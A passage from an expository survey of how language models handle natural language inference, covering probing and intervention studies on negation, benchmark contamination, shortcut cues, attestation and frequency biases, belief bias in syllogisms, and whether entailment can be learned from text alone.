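| BERT-base, SNLI | Yes | 73 | 51 | 46.1 |

For RoBERTa, the probe results were consistent with the model's behavior. Without training on HELP, the probe identified the direction of the context little better than chance, and the model systematically treated downward contexts as upward. Both improved greatly after training on HELP.

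Rozanova and colleagues see a general link between how easily a probe can read the direction and how well a model reasons, but the other two models are weaker evidence for it. BART's score on MED rose by 31 points while the probe's accuracy rose by only 3. BERT scored below 50% on MED, even though the probe could read the direction from its states in 73% of cases, the same as for the improved BART. BERT's states evidently contained information that it did not use correctly.

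### The Polarity Composition Hypothesis

Newer language models can often handle simple negation from a prompt. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, propose a procedure for this and test it inside two models. Each prompt contains one or more assumptions and a claim, and the model answers T if the claim must be true (entailment), F if it must be false (contradiction) and U if the assumptions do not settle it (neutral).

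According to the hypothesis, the model separates what a sentence describes from its *polarity*, which is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one. The equation for the answer is

r = Σ mᵢ pᵢ p_c

Here pᵢ is the polarity of assumption i and p_c is the polarity of the claim. Their product, the *relative polarity*, is +1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ. The *match* mᵢ is 1 if the assumption and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. Σ adds up the results for all the assumptions, at most one of which may match. The answer is T if r is +1, F if it is −1 and U if it is 0.

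Suppose the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA". The events match, so r = 1 × (−1) × (+1) = −1, and the claim is false. If the claim is "John did not visit PlaceA", then r = 1 × (−1) × (−1) = +1, and it is true. If the claim is "John visited PlaceB", the match is 0, so r is 0 whatever the polarities, and the answer is U.

Doan and colleagues first used three tests to check which models could do the task. In the first, the events always matched and only the polarities varied. In the second, the events differed in at least one part, so the answer was always U. The third had three assumptions, only one of which matched the claim.

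| Model | Matching events (%) | Different events (%) | Three assumptions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Only the first three models passed. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered T to nearly everything, so they may have failed to follow the answer format. OLMo 3 7B's failure is more interesting, because a model of that name scored 88.8% on MultiNLI in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests. In this test, it often gave a definite answer about one event based on a different one.

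In the third test, Doan and colleagues also added or removed a negation in one assumption. Changing the matching assumption this way shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between T and F 37 times as much as changing an irrelevant one. For Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15. So both models behaved largely as the equation predicts, though other procedures could produce the same answers.

### Interventions on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini

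Doan and colleagues tested the procedure itself with *Distributed Alignment Search*, a form of interchange intervention that replaces only a small component of a hidden state. Without changing the model's weights, a training algorithm searches for 64 directions in the state that carry one variable, such as the match. The intervention then copies the values along these directions from the source state to the base state.

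A swap could succeed just because the copied component carried the source's answer. To test for this, one control uses a source in which both polarities differ from the base. The two reversals cancel out, so the source and base have the same answer, but copying only the claim's polarity should still reverse the base's answer. The table gives the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer, for whichever control had the lowest share. The two positions are the end of the claim and the point just before the model answers.

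| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim (%) | Qwen3-8B, before answer (%) | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim (%) | Phi-4 Mini, before answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption's polarity | 70.2 | 15.3 | 68.3 | 41.7 |
| Claim's polarity | 88.1 | 13.3 | 77.0 | 52.4 |
| Match | 90.7 | 62.9 | 88.4 | 68.9 |
| Relative polarity | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

The pattern suggests that the models first register the separate polarities, then compare them and carry the result forward. Scrambling these components at the end of the claim also lowered accuracy by 36 to 60 percentage points more than scrambling random components of the same size did.

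The near-perfect figures for relative polarity don't establish that the model compares polarities. When the events match, relative polarity is +1 exactly when the answer is T, so the component could instead carry the model's decision between T and F. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these two possibilities. The figures for the event match and the separate polarities are lower, but they are better evidence for the individual steps.

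Another experiment tested whether the match and relative polarity work together. The base had no matching assumption, so its answer was U. Doan and colleagues copied the match from one source and the relative polarity from another. The two swaps together produced the predicted T or F in 92% to 99% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 63% to 92% for Phi-4 Mini. Neither swap alone did so in more than 12.5% of cases.

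The component for relative polarity did not keep the same meaning across prompts. When Doan and colleagues copied it from a prompt without a match into one with a match, the answer nearly always reversed. It should have stayed the same when the two prompts had the same relative polarity, but it did so in at most 13.5% of those cases. This is evidence against a single reusable representation of the kind that Lovering and Pavlick's second test requires. But a model doesn't need to compare polarities when the events differ, so it may not compute relative polarity in those prompts at all.

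Doan and colleagues identified the component using only examples with "did not", but it worked in at least 96.8% of cases with other forms of negation, including "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". The models had apparently learned more than a response to the word "not".

The transfer to MultiNLI was only partial. Doan and colleagues used 155 sets of four pairs. They made each set by adding or removing a negation in the premise and hypothesis, and its labels follow the equation's pattern. Qwen3-8B labeled 80.2% of these pairs correctly and Phi-4 Mini 54.8%. Copying the opposite relative polarity just before the answer produced the predicted label in 83% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 65% for Phi-4 Mini, compared with only 26% and 37% at the end of the claim. The component therefore transferred best just before the answer, where it is most likely to be the decision itself.

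These results show that the two models don't work like a lookup table, at least on simple sentences. A table stores each answer separately, so copying part of one entry into another would have no predictable effect. But the procedure is much narrower than the concept of contradiction. For example, "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but the equation gives U because the subjects differ. The equation also doesn't cover monotonicity, since it would treat "dogs" and "animals" as a mismatch.

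### What can go wrong with internal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often claim more than their methods support. A probe shows that a feature and a hidden state are associated, and an intervention shows that changing the state changes the answer, on average, for the inputs tested. Neither shows that the mechanism found is the only one, because several explanations usually fit the same results.

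Interventions can also put a model into a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a state made of two numbers. Suppose all natural states are at most 1 from the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are among them. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore not a natural state.

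Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods, including Distributed Alignment Search. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers' computation, but misleading if the unnatural state activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and that happens to produce the predicted answer. The intervention would then seem to confirm that the model uses an algorithm that it doesn't run on ordinary input.

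A search for a matching component can succeed even in a model that has learned nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if they allow an arbitrarily complex translation between the two. On a task that requires working out which of two named people a sentence refers to, their translation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights.

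The version of Distributed Alignment Search that Doan and colleagues used allows only *linear* translations, which pick out fixed directions in the hidden state, so the proof does not apply to their results. But a model may store information about negation in a form that no fixed set of directions captures, so a failed linear search is weak evidence that the model lacks a procedure. A successful search is better evidence that the model has the procedure, especially if the same search fails on an untrained copy of the model.

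## Language models that are prompted and not trained on the task

Most of the failures described so far come from models fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI. A prompted model like OLMo 3 32B, which scored 89% on MultiNLI, probably didn't learn the habits of MultiNLI's workers from labelled pairs, unless its training text included such pairs.

High accuracy without training on the task weakens the main rival explanation to premise 2 of the argument, but it introduces others. The test items may have been in the model's pretraining data. The model may label a hypothesis as entailed because its pretraining data supports the hypothesis, regardless of the premise given in the test item. Or it may have picked up general regularities of written text that happen to correlate with the labels.

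Premise 3 also becomes harder to test, because an out-of-distribution test requires a known training distribution. McCoy and colleagues could search MultiNLI and count the 261 training pairs that contradict the overlap rule. Nobody can do the same for the training text of a commercial language model, which may include HANS and many articles that discuss it. A prompted model's success on HANS is therefore weaker evidence that it has learned entailment than the same result would be for BERT. Its failure is somewhat stronger evidence that it hasn't, because the model has very likely seen passive sentences and prepositional phrases in training.

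Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, still draws the older conclusion about current models. He writes that their NLI scores are high on in-domain tests but decline quickly out of domain, and infers that they rely on powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. It is unclear, though, which tests are in-domain for a prompted model.

### Llama and Mistral models on five benchmarks

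Madaan and colleagues tested three Mistral models and Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The benchmarks were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the best models reached 80% to 90% accuracy on some benchmarks. No model exceeded 70% on ANLI, though the larger ones far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT on it.

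To find out whether exposure to the test items inflates such scores, they trained two Llama-style models of their own, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of text. The check had three steps:

1. For each test item, find the share of its tokens that belong to a run of eight tokens also present in the training text.
2. Mark the items above some threshold as contaminated.
3. Subtract the accuracy on the remaining items from the accuracy on the whole test.

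Madaan and colleagues compared models' accuracy on each whole test with their accuracy on the clean items, which had little or no overlap with the training text. They found almost no gain from contamination. HANS had hardly any overlap. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI overlapped at low thresholds, but this made no difference to the scores, probably because the overlapping text was mostly premises taken from public sources. Nearly every ANLI item had some overlap, so too few clean items remained for a reliable comparison at the lowest threshold.

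The check detects copied wording but not paraphrases, and it does not show whether the label appeared next to the text. It covers only the two new models, not the six whose scores Madaan and colleagues report. The smaller of the two never scored above chance on HANS, SNLI or MultiNLI, so it had no inflated score to detect, and the result on those tests depends on the larger model alone.

### Memory or cues

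Newer evidence also counts against memorization. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the earlier word-deletion experiments on their eight prompted models and on fine-tuned ones, and measured how much of its above-chance performance each model kept. For example, a model that scores 88% on intact pairs and 66% without nouns drops from 55 points above chance to 33, so it keeps 60%.

When nouns were removed, the systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. If the systems had kept their performance on MultiNLI because they had memorized items, those with more signs of exposure to the test should have kept more of it, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no such link. Removing nouns did less harm to performance on items that a classifier could solve from the hypothesis alone.

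Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 new pairs to rule out memorization. With some words missing from these pairs, all eight models kept more of their performance on items in MultiNLI's style than on items designed to contain no cues. This advantage disappeared when function words, such as "not" and "some", were missing too. The researchers conclude that the models' resilience on familiar benchmarks comes from shortcuts in the data rather than memorization.

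A model could use a dataset's cues without training on its labels, because many of the cues are not arbitrary. People who have to write a false sentence often add a negation, and a model trained on a lot of text could infer the writer's purpose. Function words also carry much of a sentence's meaning, so losing the advantage when they are removed doesn't prove that they served only as cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis add that the models they accessed through online services showed no hypothesis-only effect on MultiNLI. They suggest that word overlap might explain those models' resilience, and they leave open whether models that reason before answering also show the contrast between MultiNLI and ANLI.

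### Forty errors on MultiNLI

Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong, and in every case they found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in the label. In one item, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The gold label is neutral, which is right by strict logic because there could be a third campaign. The model answered "entailment", as did 66 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI.

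This suggests that the model's remaining errors on MultiNLI are weak evidence of what it fails to understand. Madaan and colleagues also found ambiguous items among the model's correct answers, so the review would be stronger if they had compared the errors with a random sample of those answers. Their published examples also come from ChaosNLI, whose items are more contested than most.

On the ChaosNLI items from MultiNLI, the same model matched 64.0% of the original labels and 69.7% of the new majority labels. Even the second figure is far below its score on ordinary items. To see whether the models at least divided their probability as people divide their votes, Madaan and colleagues used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

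JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P is the distribution of human labels, Q is the model's distribution, and M is the average of the two. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. For one pair about annexing Cuba, 31 people chose neutral and 69 chose contradiction. A model that gave neutral a probability of 1 would have a divergence of 0.48 from the human labels, and one that split its probability evenly between the two labels would have a divergence of 0.03.

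Larger models came closer to the human distributions, and the 70-billion-parameter model's divergence from them fell steadily during training. All the models still differed from people much more than one group of people differs from another. This is only indirect evidence about the models' grasp of inference, because a probability of 0.3 could reflect either doubt about the right answer or a prediction that 30% of people would choose it.

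### Six kinds of cue in 2024

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight chat models with a collection called Shortcut Suite. It covers six kinds of cue. The first three are the HANS heuristics, with 3,000 pairs for each. The others come from changes to 3,000 MultiNLI pairs:

- *Negation*: adding a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis.
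- *Position*: adding a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at various places.
- *Style*: rewriting the premise in the English of the Bible.

The table shows accuracy when models answered directly and when they were prompted to think step by step. None of the prompts included solved examples. The HANS columns cover only the invalid inferences.

| Model and prompt | MultiNLI (%) | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) | Negation (%) | Position (%) | Style (%) |
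| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, direct | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 81.3 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 94.0 | 58.3 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Gemini-Pro, direct | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| Gemini-Pro, step by step | 72.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
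| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 64.7 | 77.3 | 59.3 | 35.3 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 60.7 |

GPT-4 rejected every invalid lexical overlap inference, whereas BERT had rejected 16%. GPT-4 did worse on subsequences. Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but with it GPT-4 gained 14 points on constituents and lost 12 on subsequences. A model can also use the shortcut in its written reasoning. Gemini-Pro once wrote that "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and "The professor recommended the bankers" were syntactically identical, and that the first therefore entailed the second.

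GPT-4's largest drop, from 85.6% to 54.3%, came from the added negations, but it is hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues assume that the label stays the same because the added phrase is always true. Two of their six phrases, "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change", are not obviously true. Even with the other four, a careful reader might answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention the phrase's subject, such as the color green.

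Solved examples made some models worse. When Yuan and colleagues put three solved MultiNLI pairs in the prompt, the largest Llama 2 model accepted nearly every HANS inference, valid or not. It rejected only 2% to 4% of the invalid ones, compared with 35% to 54% without examples. It still scored 57.8% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so it was not answering "entailment" every time. It behaved much like the fine-tuned BERT, although the examples had not changed its weights. ChatGLM3-6B also accepted every HANS inference, but it scored only 35.6% on MultiNLI, so it may well have been giving every pair the same answer.

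These models are all several generations old, so the scores are best treated as results from 2024. They still show that models could rely on the overlap rule even without fine-tuning.

### Following from the premise and being true anyway

A language model knows a great many facts, which creates a problem that BERT's critics seldom had to consider. A hypothesis can be true without following from the premise, and it can follow from the premise without being true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, give an example that separates the two:

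| Premise | Hypothesis | Follows from the premise | True anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | Yes | Yes |
| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | No | Yes |
| Apple bought Samsung | Apple owns Samsung | Yes | No |
| Apple owns Samsung | Apple bought Samsung | No | No |

Owning a company doesn't entail having bought it, since the owner might have founded it. Buying entails owning only in the looser sense of textual entailment, because a buyer can later sell. A model that ignored the premise and labeled each row by whether its hypothesis was true would get the first and last rows right and the middle two wrong. SNLI can't reveal this behavior, because nobody knows without the premise whether "the man" in some photo is sleeping.

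McKenna and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on Levy/Holt, a dataset that pairs short premises and hypotheses containing the same two names. They first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They counted a hypothesis as *attested* if the model called it true, meaning that the model had probably read something like it. They then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one. For the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail the hypothesis.

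After this change, few premises entailed their hypotheses. GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41% of the attested hypotheses and 19% of the others. The three models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to make this mistake when the hypothesis was attested, a tendency McKenna and colleagues call *attestation bias*. A manual check found that about 10% of the random premises entailed their hypotheses by accident, too few to account for a rate of 41%.

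*Attestation bias* has much the same effect as the cues behind a hypothesis-only baseline. But *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the bias comes from pretraining, while the baseline succeeds because of artifacts in labelled data. Cleaning up the NLI datasets would therefore not remove attestation bias.

The next table separates pairs in which the truth of the hypothesis suggests the correct label from pairs in which it suggests the wrong one. Scores are rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect performance gives 100. In the last two columns, placeholders such as "location X" replace the names so that the model can't recall facts about them.

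| Model | Real names, memory helps | Real names, memory misleads | Placeholders, memory helps | Placeholders, memory misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

With real names, two of the three models were not much better than chance on pairs where memorized information favored the wrong answer. Replacing the names with placeholders narrowed the gap between these misleading pairs and the others for all three models, but did not close it. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the two groups of pairs differ in difficulty. The bias also depended on the dataset. On the first RTE challenge, PaLM scored 87.1 on the other pairs and 83.4 on the misleading ones, while GPT-3.5 fell from 84.6 to 47.5. GPT-4 also did substantially worse on the misleading pairs in a smaller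 test.

The models' bias toward true hypotheses is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the question. GPT-3.5 could have misread its prompts, which had the form "If [premise], then [hypothesis]", because on the material conditional any such sentence with a true hypothesis is true. But LLaMA showed the same bias with the wording "[premise], which means that [hypothesis]", and the prompts included four solved examples with explanations. When McKenna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true, its errors on attested hypotheses with random premises fell only from 41.3% to 39.0%. Its errors on other hypotheses fell by about 1 point, so it had become slightly more cautious in general without separating truth from entailment.

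### Rare and common words

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, which does not depend on facts. The models were more likely to answer "entailment" when the verb phrase in the hypothesis was more common in written text than the one in the premise. In tests with random premises and placeholders instead of names, they wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common phrase.

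Word frequency works as a cue because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. "Whisper" entails "talk", and people write "talk" more often. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) compares pairs of specific and general verbs in WordNet and finds that the general ones are about three times as frequent on average. In Levy/Holt, the verbs in entailed hypotheses are more than twice as frequent as those in their premises. In MultiNLI, they are only about 5% more frequent.

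Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on a set of valid inferences about invented facts, which a model can't solve by recalling what is true. They tested the models on Levy/Holt before and after fine-tuning. The scores, out of 100, measure how well a model separates entailments from other pairs.

| Model | Before, frequency helps | Before, frequency misleads | After, frequency helps | After, frequency misleads |
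| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points where frequency pointed to the right label and hardly changed where it pointed to the wrong one. A single overall score would have made this look like better inference. The largest model changed little in either case, so the bias may grow mainly in small models.

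This cue shows that one of premises 2 and 3 can be true while the other is false. The validity of an inference does not depend on how often people write the words in it, so a model that relies on frequency is not tracking entailment. But the link between frequency and generality holds across English, so a rule based on frequency would work fairly well far beyond any one benchmark.

If models fail to use the relations between words, stating those relations in the prompt should help. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, added relations from ConceptNet, a database that records, for instance, that a dog is a kind of animal but distinct from a cat. Accuracy rose by more than 10% for some models, and the gains were clearest on pairs that were not entailments.

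### Syllogisms with false conclusions

Attestation bias resembles *belief bias*, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models for belief bias with 160 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid but has a false conclusion, while "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines" is invalid but has a true one.

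They started with 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with nonsense nouns like "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in a different order, and one with both changes. They asked each model whether the conclusion followed. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, averaged over four prompt styles and three randomness settings. The table shows those six and two weaker models. *Belief bias* is the accuracy when validity and believability agree minus the accuracy when they conflict.

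| Model | Accuracy on validity (%) | Agree (%) | Conflict (%) | Belief bias (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 1.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 96.0 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 |
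| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 |

Twelve of the 14 models had a positive bias, and the average was 10.8 points. Poddar and colleagues take this as robust evidence of belief bias, but their measure can also reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect". They count conclusions with nonsense words as unbelievable, so only 38 of the 160 conclusions are believable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agree" items are invalid, while 58 of the 78 "conflict" items are valid. A model that always answered "incorrect" would therefore score 78% on the "agree" items and 26% on the "conflict" items, a bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms, so most of its apparent bias probably comes from this tendency. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of the valid syllogisms and had a negative bias.

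The flaw hardly affects the best models, which were nearly perfect on both groups. Their results count against any general claim that language models cannot separate validity from belief, because four models were right on at least 97.5% of the items where the two conflict. The 2023 findings about GPT-3.5 and LLaMA remain good evidence about those models, but they don't describe a limit on language models in general.

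Syllogisms are an easy case, however. Four types of statement and four arrangements of the terms give only 256 standard forms, and logic textbooks list the valid ones. A model could have learned the list, but it would still have to recognize each form when the nouns were nonsense and the premises came in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to all four variants in 99% of cases, so it did separate form from content, but only for a very small part of entailment. The models were also prompted to judge whether the conclusion follows, so the results don't show how well they distinguish validity from truth without that instruction.

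### Learning entailment from text alone

If a prompted model understands entailment, it must have learned it largely from predicting text. Bender and Koller (2020) argued that predicting text cannot teach a model meaning, because text contains only the form of language and not its relation to the world. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) responded in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* with a proof that text can contain enough information to recover entailment, given certain assumptions about the people who write it.

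Their simplest case assumes that speakers pick at random from all the sentences they believe to be true. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose x is "John has at least two cats" and y is "John has at least one cat". A speaker can say x twice in any situation where John has two or more cats. Since y is also true in all of those situations, and the speaker is just as likely to pick it, x followed by y is as probable as x twice. When John has exactly one cat, a speaker can say y twice but can't say y and then x. The probability of y followed by x is therefore lower than that of y twice, which shows that y does not entail x.

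Real people don't choose true sentences at random. They try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice described. The second proof therefore assumes speakers who weigh the new information in a sentence against the cost of saying it. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side measures how likely the speaker is to add y after x instead of stopping. The right side does the same for repeating y after having just said it. If the two are equal, y adds as little after x as it does after itself, so x must already have conveyed it.

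The proof requires a model that knows the exact probability of every text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting sentences in a corpus would work for four-word sentences if the corpus had about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require a corpus about 10 million times as large. A real model would have to generalize to sentences it has never seen, and the researchers doubted that 2022 models could do so accurately enough.

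In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They scored pairs from RTE, MultiNLI, ANLI and another crowdsourced dataset by the difference between the logarithms of the two sides. The score separated entailments from other pairs better than chance and better than sentence length did, and it generally worked better for models that predicted text more accurately. In one model whose training they could follow, the separation improved sharply after about a billion tokens.

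According to the theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation, because people don't say "I have two cats. I have a cat." But the models assigned entailed sentences a higher probability than other continuations. The prediction held only for a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

The 2024 study attributes this to people repeating themselves more than the theory allows, for example when they explain something. The researchers searched six kinds of text for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. These made up at least 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles. The researchers estimate that the figure would be about 0.001% for speakers who avoid redundancy.

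The reversed result may have a simpler explanation. Entailed hypotheses usually share a topic and many words with their premises, and a sentence on the same topic is a more likely continuation whatever its logical relation to the text. A comparison with sentence length alone can't rule this out. The 2022 proof shows that a model could in principle learn about entailment from text, which removes one objection. The 2024 results show that models' probabilities carry some information about entailment. They don't show that the models learned it in the way the proof describes, or that they use it when they answer an NLI prompt.
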